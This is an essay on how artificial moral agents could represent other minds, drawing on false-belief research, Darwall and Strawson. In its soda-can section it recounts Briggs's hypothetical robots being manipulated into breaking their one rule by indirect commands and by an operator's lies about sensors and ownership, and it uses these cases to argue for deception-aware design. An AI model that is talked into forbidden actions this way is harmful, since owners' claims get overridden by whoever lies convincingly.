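# How artificial moral agents can represent and reason about other minds

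## Mindreading and second-person reasoning

An artificial moral agent is a program or robot built to let moral considerations guide its actions, whether or not it is responsible for what it does. Most of the moral situations it meets involve other agents, who have their own views of what is going on and of how others ought to treat them. Mindreading and second-person reasoning help it handle these situations. Mindreading, or theory of mind, means attributing mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to an agent, and using them to explain, predict or judge what the agent does. Second-person reasoning is reasoning about the claims that agents address to one another and about how to answer them. Responding to a demand, a complaint, an apology or a request to be let off a promise requires it.

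An artificial agent's mindreading subsystem stores and updates its representations of other agents' mental states. Engineers can write this subsystem from scratch or build it on a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed design of memories, processes and control on which researchers run many different models of thought and behaviour. Because the design stays the same across models, anyone who uses it has to decide whether other minds need a separate mechanism or whether the mechanisms for the agent's own reasoning are enough. Psychologists and philosophers have debated much the same question about people for decades.

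The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates mindreading with the example of Steve, who leaves his house. If you attribute to him a desire for a banana and the belief that there are none at home but some at the grocery shop, you can explain why he left and predict where he is going. You can also meet him there, or prepare a surprise party while he is out.

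A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be false, as when Steve believes the shop has bananas but it has sold out. A desire represents how the agent would like things to be, so it can be unsatisfied but not false. An intention is a commitment to doing something. Steve may want a banana and also want to stay in bed, but once he intends to go to the shop, he has decided to go and starts looking for his keys. Intending an outcome also differs from merely expecting it. Steve may expect the cat to slip out when he opens the door without intending to let it out.

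### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test of mindreading in 1983. In the best-known version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. Four- and five-year-olds have little difficulty answering that she will look in the basket. Many three-year-olds choose the box, where the toy really is.

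The child's answer is informative only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the toy alone, a child with no idea that Sally has beliefs could still answer correctly by saying where the toy is. Once Anne has moved the toy, the child knows it is no longer where Sally believes it is, so a child who picks the basket seems to be predicting Sally's action from her belief.

However, a child may fail the false-belief test for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the test to three groups in 1985. They found that 85 per cent of the typically developing four-year-olds and 86 per cent of the children with Down syndrome passed, but only 20 per cent of the autistic children did, although they were older than the children in either of the other groups. Debbie Zaitchik's "false photograph" story, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*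 recounts, helps test whether the autistic children had trouble with beliefs in particular or simply found the task hard. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the experimenter asks where the ball will be in the picture. Leslie and Laila Thaiss found in 1992 that typical three-year-olds fail both tasks, while autistic children do very well on the photograph task but still fail the false-belief test. General difficulty might therefore explain the three-year-olds' mistakes, but it is a poor explanation for the autistic children's.

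Success on the false-belief task might also be explained without any understanding of belief. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used a version that requires no spoken answer and reported signs of false-belief understanding at 15 months. Ted Ruffman and Perner replied that the infants might be using a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them. This objection applies even more strongly to machines, because a programmer could write that rule in a line or two. The program would then predict every time that Sally will look in the basket, but it would be wrong if somebody had telephoned to tell her about the box.

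A child who passes the test as the experimenters intended uses a metarepresentation, which is a representation of a representation. A photograph of a ball represents the ball, and a thought about what the photograph shows is a metarepresentation because it represents the photograph's content. For mental states, Leslie proposed a structure that specifies an agent, an attitude, the part of reality that the attitude concerns, and a content. In Sally's case, these are "Sally", "believes", "the marble", and "it is in the basket". Because the content has its own place in the structure, the child can record Sally's mistaken belief without sharing it.

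Metarepresentations can nest. Suppose that Sally watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the toy. "Sally believes that the toy is in the box" is now true, and it is a first-order attribution because it contains one mental state. "Anne believes that Sally believes that the toy is in the basket" is second-order because it contains two, and Anne's belief about Sally is false. The first-order attribution is enough to predict that Sally will go to the box, but an observer needs the second-order one to predict that Anne will be surprised, or to suspect that she was playing a trick.

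People also apply these concepts to themselves. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a tube of Smarties, a British sweet, and then opened it to reveal a pencil. They asked what a friend who hadn't looked inside would say was in the tube, and what the child had thought was in it before it was opened. Children who could answer one question correctly tended to answer the other correctly too. Saying "I'm sorry, I thought that was the step" also requires recognizing that one's own earlier belief was false.

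### Theory and simulation

According to the theory view, which philosophers call theory-theory, people mindread by using largely unspoken knowledge about the causes and effects of mental states. One principle might be that people who want something, and believe that a certain act will get it, tend to perform that act. Supporters disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff compare the child to a scientist who revises a theory as counterevidence builds up. On their view, three-year-olds make the mistake about Sally because their theory does not yet properly account for false beliefs. Leslie holds that the knowledge is part of an innate module that matures in the second year of life. By default the module attributes beliefs that match the facts, and a separate process has to inhibit that default. On his account, three-year-olds already have the concept of belief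 and lack only the inhibition.

The simulation view, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward independently in 1986, does without most of this stored psychology. A chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move can imagine being in the opponent's position and see what she herself would decide. She generates pretend versions of the opponent's beliefs and goals, runs her own decision-making on them without acting on the result, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. This requires little extra machinery, since she reuses what she already needs for her own decisions. The view also predicts that she will go wrong only when she has put in the wrong beliefs and goals, or when her opponent's decision-making differs from hers. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols point to experiments in which people systematically mispredict what others will do although neither fault seems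 likely. Theory-theorists can explain such errors by gaps in the folk theory.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an emerging consensus that people understand other minds both by applying a theory of how minds work and by simulating them, though some philosophers in the phenomenological tradition doubt that either kind of mindreading is the main way people understand one another. The debate has also affected the terminology. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled specialists, 80 per cent of whom agreed to reserve "theory of mind" for one of several ways of attributing mental states, the use of folk-psychological knowledge. For the general ability, 82 per cent preferred "mentalizing" to "mindreading", but both words remain in use. The choice between theory and simulation matters to people building machines, because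 a machine that makes decisions very differently from a person will get little help from simulating people with its own decision procedure, unless it can adjust that procedure to resemble theirs.

### The foot example

The child who watches the story of Sally and Anne only has to predict what Sally will do, and nobody in the story asks anything of the child. The task changes when the other party makes a claim on the observer.

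In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Stephen Darwall (2007) imagines that someone is standing on your foot and compares two ways of giving him a reason to get off. One is to get him to see that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will see your pain as a bad state of affairs that there is reason to end. That reason applies to anyone who can end the pain, and it applies to him because he happens to be well placed to do so. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. Even a whimper addressed to no one could give him this reason.

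Alternatively, you might demand that he move. This gives him a reason that concerns him in particular, as the person standing on your foot. He can sensibly accept it only if he accepts that you have the authority to demand this of him, and he must then also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, meaning one that holds because somebody with the authority to make a claim on you can address it to you. This definition leaves open what gives a person that authority and what the addressee must be capable of.

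A military example in the review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the contrast clearer. A sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. If the sergeant loves watching soldiers exercise, the push-ups would please him, and that is a reason of sorts. But the private who obeys the order acts on a different reason, that someone entitled to give the order has given it. If the sergeant belonged to the Red Army and the private to the White, the push-ups would please the sergeant just as much, but his order would give the private no reason to do them.

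It is hard to believe that the act of demanding creates every second-personal reason, since the man on your foot would then have been under no obligation until you spoke. Darwall holds both that addressing someone gives him a reason he would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that these two claims together lead to a related dilemma. The reviewer suggests a more charitable reading, on which some demands are always in force on behalf of the moral community, whether or not anyone voices them. On that reading, your "get off my foot" partly invokes a standing demand. It also does something a stranger's remark could not, because the foot is yours and it is up to you whether to insist, let the matter go or forgive. An artificial agent would have to keep track of both the standing demands on it and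 what a particular person has just demanded.

### Resentment, excuse and exemption

People usually resent it when someone ignores a valid claim. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and other responses to the good or ill will that another person shows. Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. Similarly, a benefit calls for my gratitude if someone meant it for me, but not if it was a side effect of his plans.

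People other than the victim can also have these attitudes. A bystander who sees someone tread contemptuously on another person may feel indignation on the victim's behalf, and the person who did it may feel guilt. Darwall adopts this part of Strawson's account. In an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, he described blame as an attitude that implicitly addresses a demand to its target, and held that wrong acts are blameworthy unless the agent has an adequate excuse.

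Much therefore depends on what counts as an excuse. An excuse, such as "he didn't know", "he didn't mean to", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative", gives the injured party a reason to think the injury did not express the ill will or disregard that people resent, while still seeing the agent as a responsible person. Ignorance is a matter of belief, but a man who was pushed onto your hand may have known exactly where it was, so a subsystem that recorded only what people know would miss the excuses that don't rest on ignorance.

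"He's only a child" is a different kind of plea, an exemption, which shows that the agent lacks the capacities that responsibility requires. Strawson's other examples involve severe mental disorder. An exemption can apply even when the agent means harm, as when a two-year-old stamps on your hand to hurt you. It discourages us from holding the agent to the ordinary demand for goodwill. We instead take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing the other as someone to manage, treat or train. He remarks that you can fight a person you see wholly in this way, or talk to him, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. He adds that people sometimes take this attitude towards normal adults, as a refuge from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy, though they cannot keep it up for long. Intermediate pleas such as "he wasn't himself" set the agent's ordinary standing aside for a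 time.

### What a rule leaves out

A hospital robot that is good at detecting feet can probably keep a rule that nobody may stand on anyone else's foot, and notice when others break it, without representing any beliefs. But whether someone has broken a rule against lying depends on what they believe. A visitor who gives the robot a wrong address has lied only if she believed the address was wrong, so the robot cannot tell from the error alone whether she broke the rule.

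Even when the rule is as simple as not standing on people's feet, detecting a breach does not settle how to respond. If a visitor is standing on a patient's foot and has not noticed, someone should tell him. If he has noticed and stays there, the patient has grounds to protest and he owes her an apology. If another visitor shoved him, her complaint is with that visitor, and if he is two years old, someone should lift him off. The pressure on the foot may be the same in each case. Establishing that he did not know is not enough either, because someone who never looks where he is stepping can be at fault for not knowing.

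The rule also does not specify who may complain. Darwall describes a person who scrupulously observes a norm against stepping on feet, and who may give it more weight than any other reason, but who denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. Such a person can follow the norm without fail, but by Darwall's argument he still cannot accept that anyone has a right to his care, or that he would have to answer to anyone for a lapse. A robot that had only the rule would be no better placed. If it stepped on someone, it could treat "get off my foot" as evidence of pain and move away, but it could not recognise the words as a complaint that called for an answer.

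## What the subsystem must represent

To recognise "get off my foot" as a complaint, a robot has to know things about the speaker, such as what she thinks has happened and what she thinks she is entitled to. A mindreading subsystem would have to supply this information. How much it must supply varies with the exchange, because an excuse or an apology depends on different facts about the other person than a demand does. A very simple moral rule is enough to illustrate most of these facts.

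### The soda-can robot

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs (2012) imagines a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours. The robot knows who owns each tower, and its one moral rule is never to knock down a tower that its operator does not own. The operator owns every tower except the red one, which belongs to a man who isn't there, and she wants the red one knocked down.

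Briggs chose a trivial rule on purpose. Researchers in machine ethics had focused on how a robot should judge a situation once it has a correct description of it, such as that a soldier is surrendering. Any program can apply the soda-can rule perfectly, so if the red tower falls, the fault must be in the information the robot fed into the rule. The designs that follow are imaginary, and Briggs reports no trials of them.

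The operator first tells the robot to knock down the red tower of cans, and it refuses. She then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight. Nothing in the robot's program connects going straight with knocking things down, so it drives into the tower. The programmer can add the missing inference, but the operator might next have the robot push over a green tower that topples into the red one. Every new ability, such as throwing or repainting, gives her more ways around the refusal, and a robot that checked every possibility before moving would hardly move. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without checking all of them.

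Even if the programmer solves that problem, the operator can lie. Briggs calls the next design GI-1, for "gullible idiot", because it believes whatever the operator says. When GI-1 refuses to go forward, the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower in front of it is really green, so it drives into the tower. Believing the user is a natural starting point, since most dialogue systems help people with tasks such as booking a flight, where the user has no reason to deceive them.

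GI-2 can check its own sensors and trusts them over what the operator says. She tells it that the red tower's former owner has just given her the tower. Cameras can't show who owns a tower, so GI-2 has no evidence against her claim, and the tower falls again. Her claim might have been true, in which case the robot would have done nothing wrong.

The third design is GI/PS-1, with "PS" for "paranoid skeptic". It believes the operator until she orders something the rule forbids, and after that it believes nothing she says. The dishonest operator can't fool it, but it soon becomes useless to honest users. If someone forgets which tower is which and gives a forbidden order by mistake, she can't explain the mistake because the robot no longer believes her.

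GI/PS-1 needs a way to tell an intended wrong from a mistake. Briggs proposes that the robot establish three facts: that the operator knows the rule, that she realises her command will destroy the forbidden tower, and that, knowing both, she still wants the robot to carry it out. If she doesn't know the rule or has mixed up the towers, the robot should correct her and go on cooperating.

The robot might find out the operator's motives by talking to her. In Briggs's sample conversation, the robot refuses the order to knock down the red tower and cites the rule. When the operator then tells it to go straight, it points out that this would knock the tower down, and she says "Oh, right" and apologises. This prevents the damage but leaves her motives unclear, because she might have said the same thing whether she had forgotten about the tower or had been trying to trick the robot into hitting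 it.

Briggs admits that it is hard to judge whether someone is trustworthy by interpreting what that person says, and offers no full solution. One promising lead is work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on doctors whose patients may be lying to get painkillers. In their work, the doctor considers several hypotheses about the patient's state of mind, such as ignorance or ill intent, and looks for the one that best explains what the patient says.

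The three facts also need refinement. Suppose the operator mistakenly believes that the owner has given her the red tower. She knows the rule, knows the tower will fall, and wants it to. Her mistake is about whether the rule forbids it, so the robot has to represent her beliefs about what will happen separately from her beliefs about who owns what. An operator threatened by someone else could meet all three of Briggs's conditions and still have an excuse, because she has no reasonable alternative.

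### Darwall's conditions for a valid demand

The lie that defeated GI-2 was about ownership. Ownership matters here because of what it lets the owner demand of other people, so a robot that tracks ownership needs some account of what makes a demand valid.

Darwall defines four notions in terms of one another. You have practical authority over me if I have a second-personal reason to comply with your valid claims and am responsible to you for complying. I am responsible to you if you have the authority to make such claims on me. A claim is valid if it falls within that authority. A second-personal reason is the reason a valid claim gives me to comply.

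These definitions form a circle, and Darwall intends them to. He concludes that premises which contain none of these notions cannot entail a conclusion that contains one. If he is right, mindreading alone cannot establish that the owner may forbid the demolition, even if the robot knows everything that the owner and the operator believe and want. The programmer has to supply a principle that already mentions authority, such as that owners may forbid others to damage their property, or find a way for the robot to learn one. The robot could then store authority as a relation between two people and a kind of act. The owner would have authority over the operator about wrecking the red tower, but not about wrecking the operator's own green one.

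On Darwall's account, authority also includes more than the power to forbid. If someone violates your rights, you can demand compensation, release them from paying it, or forgive them. Darwall distinguishes this kind of right, a claim right, from a liberty right, which means only that nobody has the authority to demand that you refrain. The operator has a liberty right to knock down her own towers, but the owner of the red tower has a claim right that she leave it standing, which he can waive.

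A duty can concern something without being owed to it. Korsgaard (2007) gives an example in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*. We may have a duty to look after artistic treasures in our care, but we do not owe that duty to the treasures. The robot's rule concerns towers in the same way. To know who has a complaint when a tower falls, the robot must also represent the person to whom others owe their restraint.

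On Darwall's view, as Korsgaard summarizes it, anyone who makes a demand must assume that she has the authority to bind the other person. She must also assume that he has what Darwall calls second-personal competence, meaning that he can acknowledge the demand as a reason and freely impose it on himself, rather than give in out of fear of her. Finally, she must assume that he will be accountable, to her and to himself, if he does not comply. Darwall calls these the normative felicity conditions of making a demand. If they fail, the speaker may still get her way, but she has not given the other person a second-personal reason.

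The competence condition distinguishes demands from advice. You can tell a patient that he has good reason to take his medicine even if he will never understand why, and you can ask him to trust you. But Darwall argues that you cannot sensibly hold someone responsible for ignoring a demand if he couldn't appreciate the reason for it even when you pointed it out.

The condition also separates demands from threats. Suppose the sergeant who ordered the push-ups sees that the private is about to disobey and reminds him that the penalty is detention. The reminder is notice of a legitimate sanction if the sergeant has the authority to impose it, and coercion if he doesn't. The private may do the push-ups either way, so a robot that recorded only whether people comply would miss the difference.

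Korsgaard thinks that anyone who can ask whether to act on a desire already has authority over herself and so can bind herself, whereas Darwall thinks we discover this capacity only in responding to other people's demands. But she concedes that self-reflection alone would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way, and that the idea of owing it to you requires the second-personal reason.

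Darwall analyses moral concepts but says less about the psychology behind them. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) try to supply that psychology in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*. On their account, people who make and answer demands need language and some self-control, and they need emotions because resentment can convey an unspoken demand. They must also attribute intentions, keep track of what others know and recognise emotional expressions.

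Isern-Mas and Gomila also disagree with Darwall about what makes a claim legitimate. Darwall holds that a claim can be valid even if nobody has voiced it, whereas they ground legitimacy in how people actually make and recognise demands. A robot built on Darwall's view could work out some of the claims people have on it before anyone spoke. On Isern-Mas and Gomila's view, it would have to learn them from the people around it, and it would need a way to tell the claims people accept from those they merely tolerate.

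### Five acts and what they require

So far the robot has only received orders. Suppose it now tells the operator to leave the red tower alone, and blames her when she destroys it. On another day the robot knocks the tower down itself and has to answer to the owner. The table lists what it would need to represent about the person it is speaking to. Most of the entries follow from Darwall's account and from Strawson's treatment of excuses, though Darwall does not break the acts down like this. Whether a robot could have any authority of its own is a separate question, and when it demands or blames it may only be speaking on the owner's behalf.

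| | Demand, to the operator: "Leave the red tower alone" | Blame, to the operator: "You shouldn't have destroyed it" | Excuse, to the owner: "I took it for the green one" | Apology, to the owner: "I'm sorry I knocked it down" | Promise, to the owner: "I'll rebuild it by noon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | Whether she knows what her action will do to the tower | Whether she knew at the time which tower would fall | What he thinks happened | Whether he knows that the robot did it | What he thinks the robot is offering to do |
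| Knowledge of the norm | Whether she knows the rule or can grasp it | Whether she knew the rule or should have known it | How much care he thinks the rule requires | Which of his claims he thinks the robot ignored | Whether he understands what a promise commits the robot to |
| Intention | Whether she means to destroy the tower | Whether she meant it to fall | Whether he means to press the complaint | Whether he is seeking repair, acknowledgement or both | Whether he plans to rely on the promise |
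| Ability | Whether she can stop, and can accept the demand as a reason | Whether she had a reasonable alternative | Whether he can understand the explanation | Whether he can understand an admission of fault | Whether he is free to accept or refuse |
| Claimed authority | Whether she claims the tower is hers | Whether she claims to have had permission | Whether he claims a right to an explanation | Whether he claims compensation or is willing to forgive | Whether he insists on the promise or waives it |
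| Beliefs about the robot | That it is speaking to her, for the owner | That it is holding her to the rule | That it knew whose tower it was | That it does or doesn't recognise his claim | That it intends to rebuild the tower |
| Lowest order of attribution | First | First | Second | Second | Second |

The bottom row gives the minimum number of nested mental states the robot must attribute to perform the act with understanding. People often say sorry out of habit while attributing far fewer, and a robot could say it from a script.

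To make the demand, the robot has to represent that the operator intends to destroy the tower and that she can recognise the owner's right to forbid it. A right is not a mental state, so both attributions are first-order. She also has to realise that the robot has told her to stop. Telling her is an act, not a mental state, so attributing this belief to her is first-order too.

Blame can be first-order too. The robot may blame the operator because she knew that the tower was someone else's and meant it to fall. Darwall says that when we blame someone we tell her "you are to blame", not just "I blame you", and imply that she should be able to see this for herself. That again requires her to recognise a fault, which is one mental state. Blame for other wrongs is more complicated. If the robot blames her for lying about the colour, it has to represent that she wanted it to believe something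 false, which is a desire about a belief.

An agent's excuse has to answer the other person's complaint, which is often about the agent's state of mind. If the owner believes that the robot knew whose tower it was, "I took it for the green one" answers him. If he already knows about the mix-up and is complaining that the robot should have checked, the same excuse doesn't answer him. To tell these cases apart, the robot must represent what the owner believes about the robot's beliefs.

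A promise creates a new claim. In an example from the review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one party has delivered ten guns and the other promises ten pounds of butter in return. The second party may have many good reasons to deliver, but the obligation consists in the first party's authority to demand the butter. If the robot only predicted that it would have the tower up by noon, the owner could be disappointed but could not demand the work. When it promises, it gives him that authority and invites him to believe that it intends to do the work. Representing his belief about its intention is a second-order attribution. The robot must also remember the promise until it has done the work or the owner has released it.

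### Why an apology needs more than a demand

When the robot tells the operator to leave the tower alone, the demand succeeds if she accepts that the owner may forbid the demolition and stops for that reason. What she thinks of the robot's feelings about the tower hardly matters. An apology depends much more on what the hearer makes of the speaker's attitude. Darwall counts apologising among the natural expressions of guilt. Someone who apologises makes himself answerable to the person he has wronged and acknowledges that person's authority to hold him responsible. For the owner to take the robot's words this way, he has to believe that the robot recognises his claim. The robot is then representing two mental states, its own recognition and the owner's belief about it.

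Silently rebuilding the tower of cans would not achieve the same thing, because it would make good the owner's loss without showing him that the robot realised he did not deserve it. Darwall quotes Adam Smith's remark that resentment aims less at making the offender suffer than at making him realise that the person he injured did not deserve such treatment. To acknowledge the owner's feelings as well, the robot needs a third-order attribution, because the owner must believe that the robot understands that he resents what it did.

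An apology can go wrong when the robot lacks these attributions. If the owner thinks the cat knocked the tower over, a bare "I'm sorry" will sound like sympathy. If he thinks the robot did it out of spite, the same words may sound like a confession. The robot has to know which of these he believes before it can tell whether to start by admitting what it did or by explaining that it made a mistake.

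Understanding one of these acts usually takes one more order of representation than performing it, because the hearer has to attribute an intention that the speaker only has to have. When the owner demands that the robot keep away from his tower, he wants it to recognise his right, not just retreat from his shouting. To distinguish his demand from a threat, the robot has to represent that he wants it to recognise his right, which is a second-order representation.

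To recognize the deception, GI-1 would have needed a second-order attribution, that its operator wanted it to believe the tower was green. A faked excuse is harder to detect because it involves three nested mental states. If she says she mistook the red tower for the green one, a suspicious robot has to consider that she wants it to believe that she believed the tower was green. A robot that can only represent what she believes will be easy to deceive, even in a setting as simple as a room full of soda cans.

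### Knowing that the claim is addressed to you

An address must have an addressee, if only an implicit one, as Darwall notes in *Bipolar Obligation*. The robot therefore has to work out when it is the addressee. Suppose two robots of the same make are in the room and the owner shouts, "Robot 7, stop!" Robot 7 may know that Robot 7 is heading for the red tower and that Robot 7 ought to stop. But that knowledge gives it no reason to brake unless it also represents itself as Robot 7. Philosophers call this a de se representation, meaning a representation of something as about oneself.

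*First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) argues that responsibility requires first-person representations. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine that doctors have invented a substance that changes the colour of your nose if you have COVID-19. Marta takes it and looks in the mirror, but a trick of the light hides the change, and she sets off for the cinema. On the way out she hears a neighbour shout that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she has learned that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she is doing it herself. They conclude that she is not responsible for going out infected.

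More facts about its surroundings would not necessarily help a robot work out which robot it is. In an argument adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every fact about their surroundings that could be written down in a book. One of them is naming events aloud while the other beeps, and both know which one is beeping. Each fact rules out some ways the surroundings might be, and together the facts leave only one. Neither robot can deduce from them which of the two it is.

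Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that a variable, tag or name that belongs only to the system is enough to solve this problem. They seem to be right about a variable that the robot merely looks up, such as one called "self" and set to "Robot 7", since it adds one more name to the list. A better design would route any instruction about "self" directly to the robot's own wheels, so that the robot would not have to identify itself first. This may be all that Robot 7 needs to brake when the owner shouts, but it is much less clear whether this design would make the robot responsible for hitting the tower.

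Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller use a process of elimination to work out what the subsystem must represent. Philosophers commonly set two conditions on responsibility. The control condition requires an agent to be able to detect and respond to reasons for and against its actions. The epistemic condition requires the agent to be aware of its action, whether the action is right or wrong, the consequences and the alternatives.

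They find no barrier in principle to a machine meeting most of these requirements. People can tell a swimmer needs help when they notice him yelling and waving his arms, and a machine can notice the same things. Machines already predict the consequences of different choices, sometimes better than people do. To tell right from wrong, a machine could use a function that assigns a moral value to each combination of action and circumstances. The remaining requirement is that the agent be aware of the action as its own. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of someone who is asked why she is ringing a bell and says she didn't know she was ringing it, which shows that she isn't ringing it intentionally.

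If this is correct, the responsibility of artificial systems depends on what it takes to have de se representations, which philosophers dispute. Some explain these representations in terms of conscious experience. Sebastián has proposed instead that the most basic ones depend on self-maintenance, the way a living thing maintains the conditions for its own survival. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself in this sense. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor deny that de se representations are a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that if these sceptics are right, the common intuition that machines cannot be responsible is probably unjustified.

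The elimination may be too quick about right and wrong, though. A function that labels actions as permissible or impermissible, without representing whom they wrong, would be enough for Darwall's scrupulous rule-follower, who denies that he answers to anybody. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller discuss a related objection, that machines do not understand how their conduct affects their moral relationships with others. They reply that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already hold an intelligible conversation, so such systems might manage a moral one. But a system may converse fluently and still lose track of who owes what to whom, so awareness of other people's claims seems to belong on the list too.

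### Comparison with a formal definition

A specification based on demands and apologies might differ from one an AI researcher would write for mindreading in general. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that researchers have built partial models without first defining what they were trying to build, and proposes eight principles that a machine theory of mind should satisfy. The soda-can robot can illustrate each one.

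| Cuzzolin's principle | What it could mean for the soda-can robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Update models continually from experience | Remember that this operator has lied about colours |
| 2. Without evidence about others, simulate them with one's own thinking | Assume at first that a new operator reasons as the robot does |
| 3. Learn from both observation and interaction | Watch her with other robots as well as dealing with her directly |
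| 4. Combine simulation with forming and testing hypotheses | Ask what it would do in her place, and test whether she is confused or lying |
| 5. Seek new evidence to resolve ambiguities | Ask her whether she realises that the tower is red |
| 6. Handle higher-order attributions | Consider that she may want it to believe that the tower is green |
| 7. Produce several kinds of output | Infer her beliefs, intentions and emotions, and predict her next command |
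| 8. Treat conclusions about other minds as uncertain | Keep both explanations open until the evidence favours one |

GI/PS-1 breaks several of these. It treats a single forbidden order as proof of bad intent, then ignores explanations that might change its assessment.

Cuzzolin's formal definition starts with an observer that encounters an agent *a* in an environment *e*. *A* is the set of possible agents, *E* the set of possible environments, *M* the set of possible models, and *O* the set of possible "insights", which is Cuzzolin's word for a model's outputs. Machine theory of mind is the problem of learning a mapping

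*f* : *A* × *E* → *M*

from an agent in an environment to a model of that agent. Each model *m* is itself a mapping

*m* : *E* → *O*

from an environment to insights about the agent. In the soda-can case, *f* takes the operator and the room and returns a model of the operator. The robot then applies this model to the current scene and might get the insight that she has mixed up the towers.

A second version of the definition separates the agent from the surroundings. The mapping becomes *f* : 2^*A* → *M*, where 2^*A* is the set of all classes of agents, so the choice of model depends only on the kind of agent the observer faces. The observer considers the environment later, when applying the model. The robot could start with a model of operators in general and, after enough dealings with this operator, switch to a model of her alone, since a class may have just one member. The mapping *f*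 also changes as the observer learns.

Most entries in the table of acts fit this framework easily. The exceptions are authority and obligation, which none of the eight principles mentions. Norms and moral judgements come up only in passing, for example in a remark that some virtual agents use rules to handle social norms. The definition does not rule any of these out, because Cuzzolin deliberately makes no assumptions about what kinds of insight a model should produce. A designer could therefore add "the owner may forbid this" to *O*.

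Authority would not fit very well into Cuzzolin's definition, however. An insight in that definition is about the agent the observer is modelling, such as that agent's intention, likely decision or emotional state. Authority is a relation between people, and in Briggs's story the person who has it is not in the room.

It is also unclear how the system would learn about authority. Cuzzolin suggests several objectives for training the observer: matching its predictions to what it observes, earning rewards from its interactions, forming hypotheses that pass statistical tests, and reducing its uncertainty. If everyone in the laboratory gives way to the operator because she shouts, a model that assigns her authority over every tower would predict their behaviour very well, even though she has no right to touch the red one. Over that tower she has what Darwall calls de facto authority, which people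 treat as genuine, but not de jure authority, which is genuine. The designer could penalise the robot for obeying her, but would then be supplying the judgement about who has authority, as Darwall's point about premises and conclusions suggests.

The framework also needs to address the observer itself, which is not in the set *A* of other agents. Simulating others with its own thinking gives the observer a model of how it reasons, but the principles do not require it to recognise that it is the robot in someone else's belief that "Robot 7 did it".

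A designer starting from Cuzzolin's framework could fill these gaps by keeping a record of claims alongside the models of individual agents. Each entry would list who holds the claim, who must comply with it, what it covers and whether the holder has waived it. The robot would also have to identify which entries concern itself. With such a record, GI-2 could have worked out that the operator's story, if true, would transfer the claim to her, and waited until it could ask the owner.

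## How rich a model of the other mind to build

A robot with a record of claims can look up who may forbid the destruction of which tower. It still has to work out what the people in the room have noticed, what they want and what they mean, and its designer has to decide how detailed a model of them this requires. The robot might store no beliefs and respond directly to faces, voices and movements. It might keep a minimal model that tracks little more than where each person last came across each object. Or it might attribute full propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or hoping whose content can follow the word "that", as in "she believes that the owner has given her the tower".

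### Responding without a stored model

People who doubt that mindreading plays much part in daily life often point out how many explanations a single action can have. Westra's *Spontaneous Mindreading* gives the example of taking the metro instead of driving. Someone may do this to protect the environment, save on parking or lose a pursuer on the crowded platform, and the list has no obvious end. If understanding people meant searching that list, nobody could keep up with an ordinary conversation.

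Westra defends mindreading after describing several alternatives, which philosophers often call interactionist. Shaun Gallagher holds that people learn what others think and feel through automatic processes that resemble perception. Daniel Hutto holds that people predict behaviour from familiar stories and social norms. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argue that some social abilities emerge from the interaction itself, so no description of a single participant could explain them.

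Isern-Mas and Gomila take a milder position and combine it with Darwall's account of claims. They think that people who are face to face implicitly attribute intentions and emotions to each other as they react. If a stranger shoves you in the street and walks on, you feel indignant, and by showing it you already demand some acknowledgement. If the stranger notices, they may show regret or stop to help you. Neither of you has to reason about the other as a detached observer. A robot built this way would detect the protest, step back, show regret and watch whether the other person calmed down.

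Isern-Mas and Gomila's account also covers emotional bonds, which a robot focused on beliefs might miss. Suppose you promised to have dinner with your friend Patrick but missed it because you stopped at a car accident where only you could help the victim. You were right to stop, so on their reading of Darwall, Patrick's resentment and your guilt are both unjustified. Yet you would be puzzled if he didn't mind at all, and he would be puzzled if you explained your absence without any guilt. They conclude that these emotions reflect the bond between friends even when the excuse is good.

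Isern-Mas and Gomila also suggest how a community's norms arise. People take turns making and receiving demands with many different partners, until similar situations draw similar responses. A shared norm can then emerge without anyone arguing for it.

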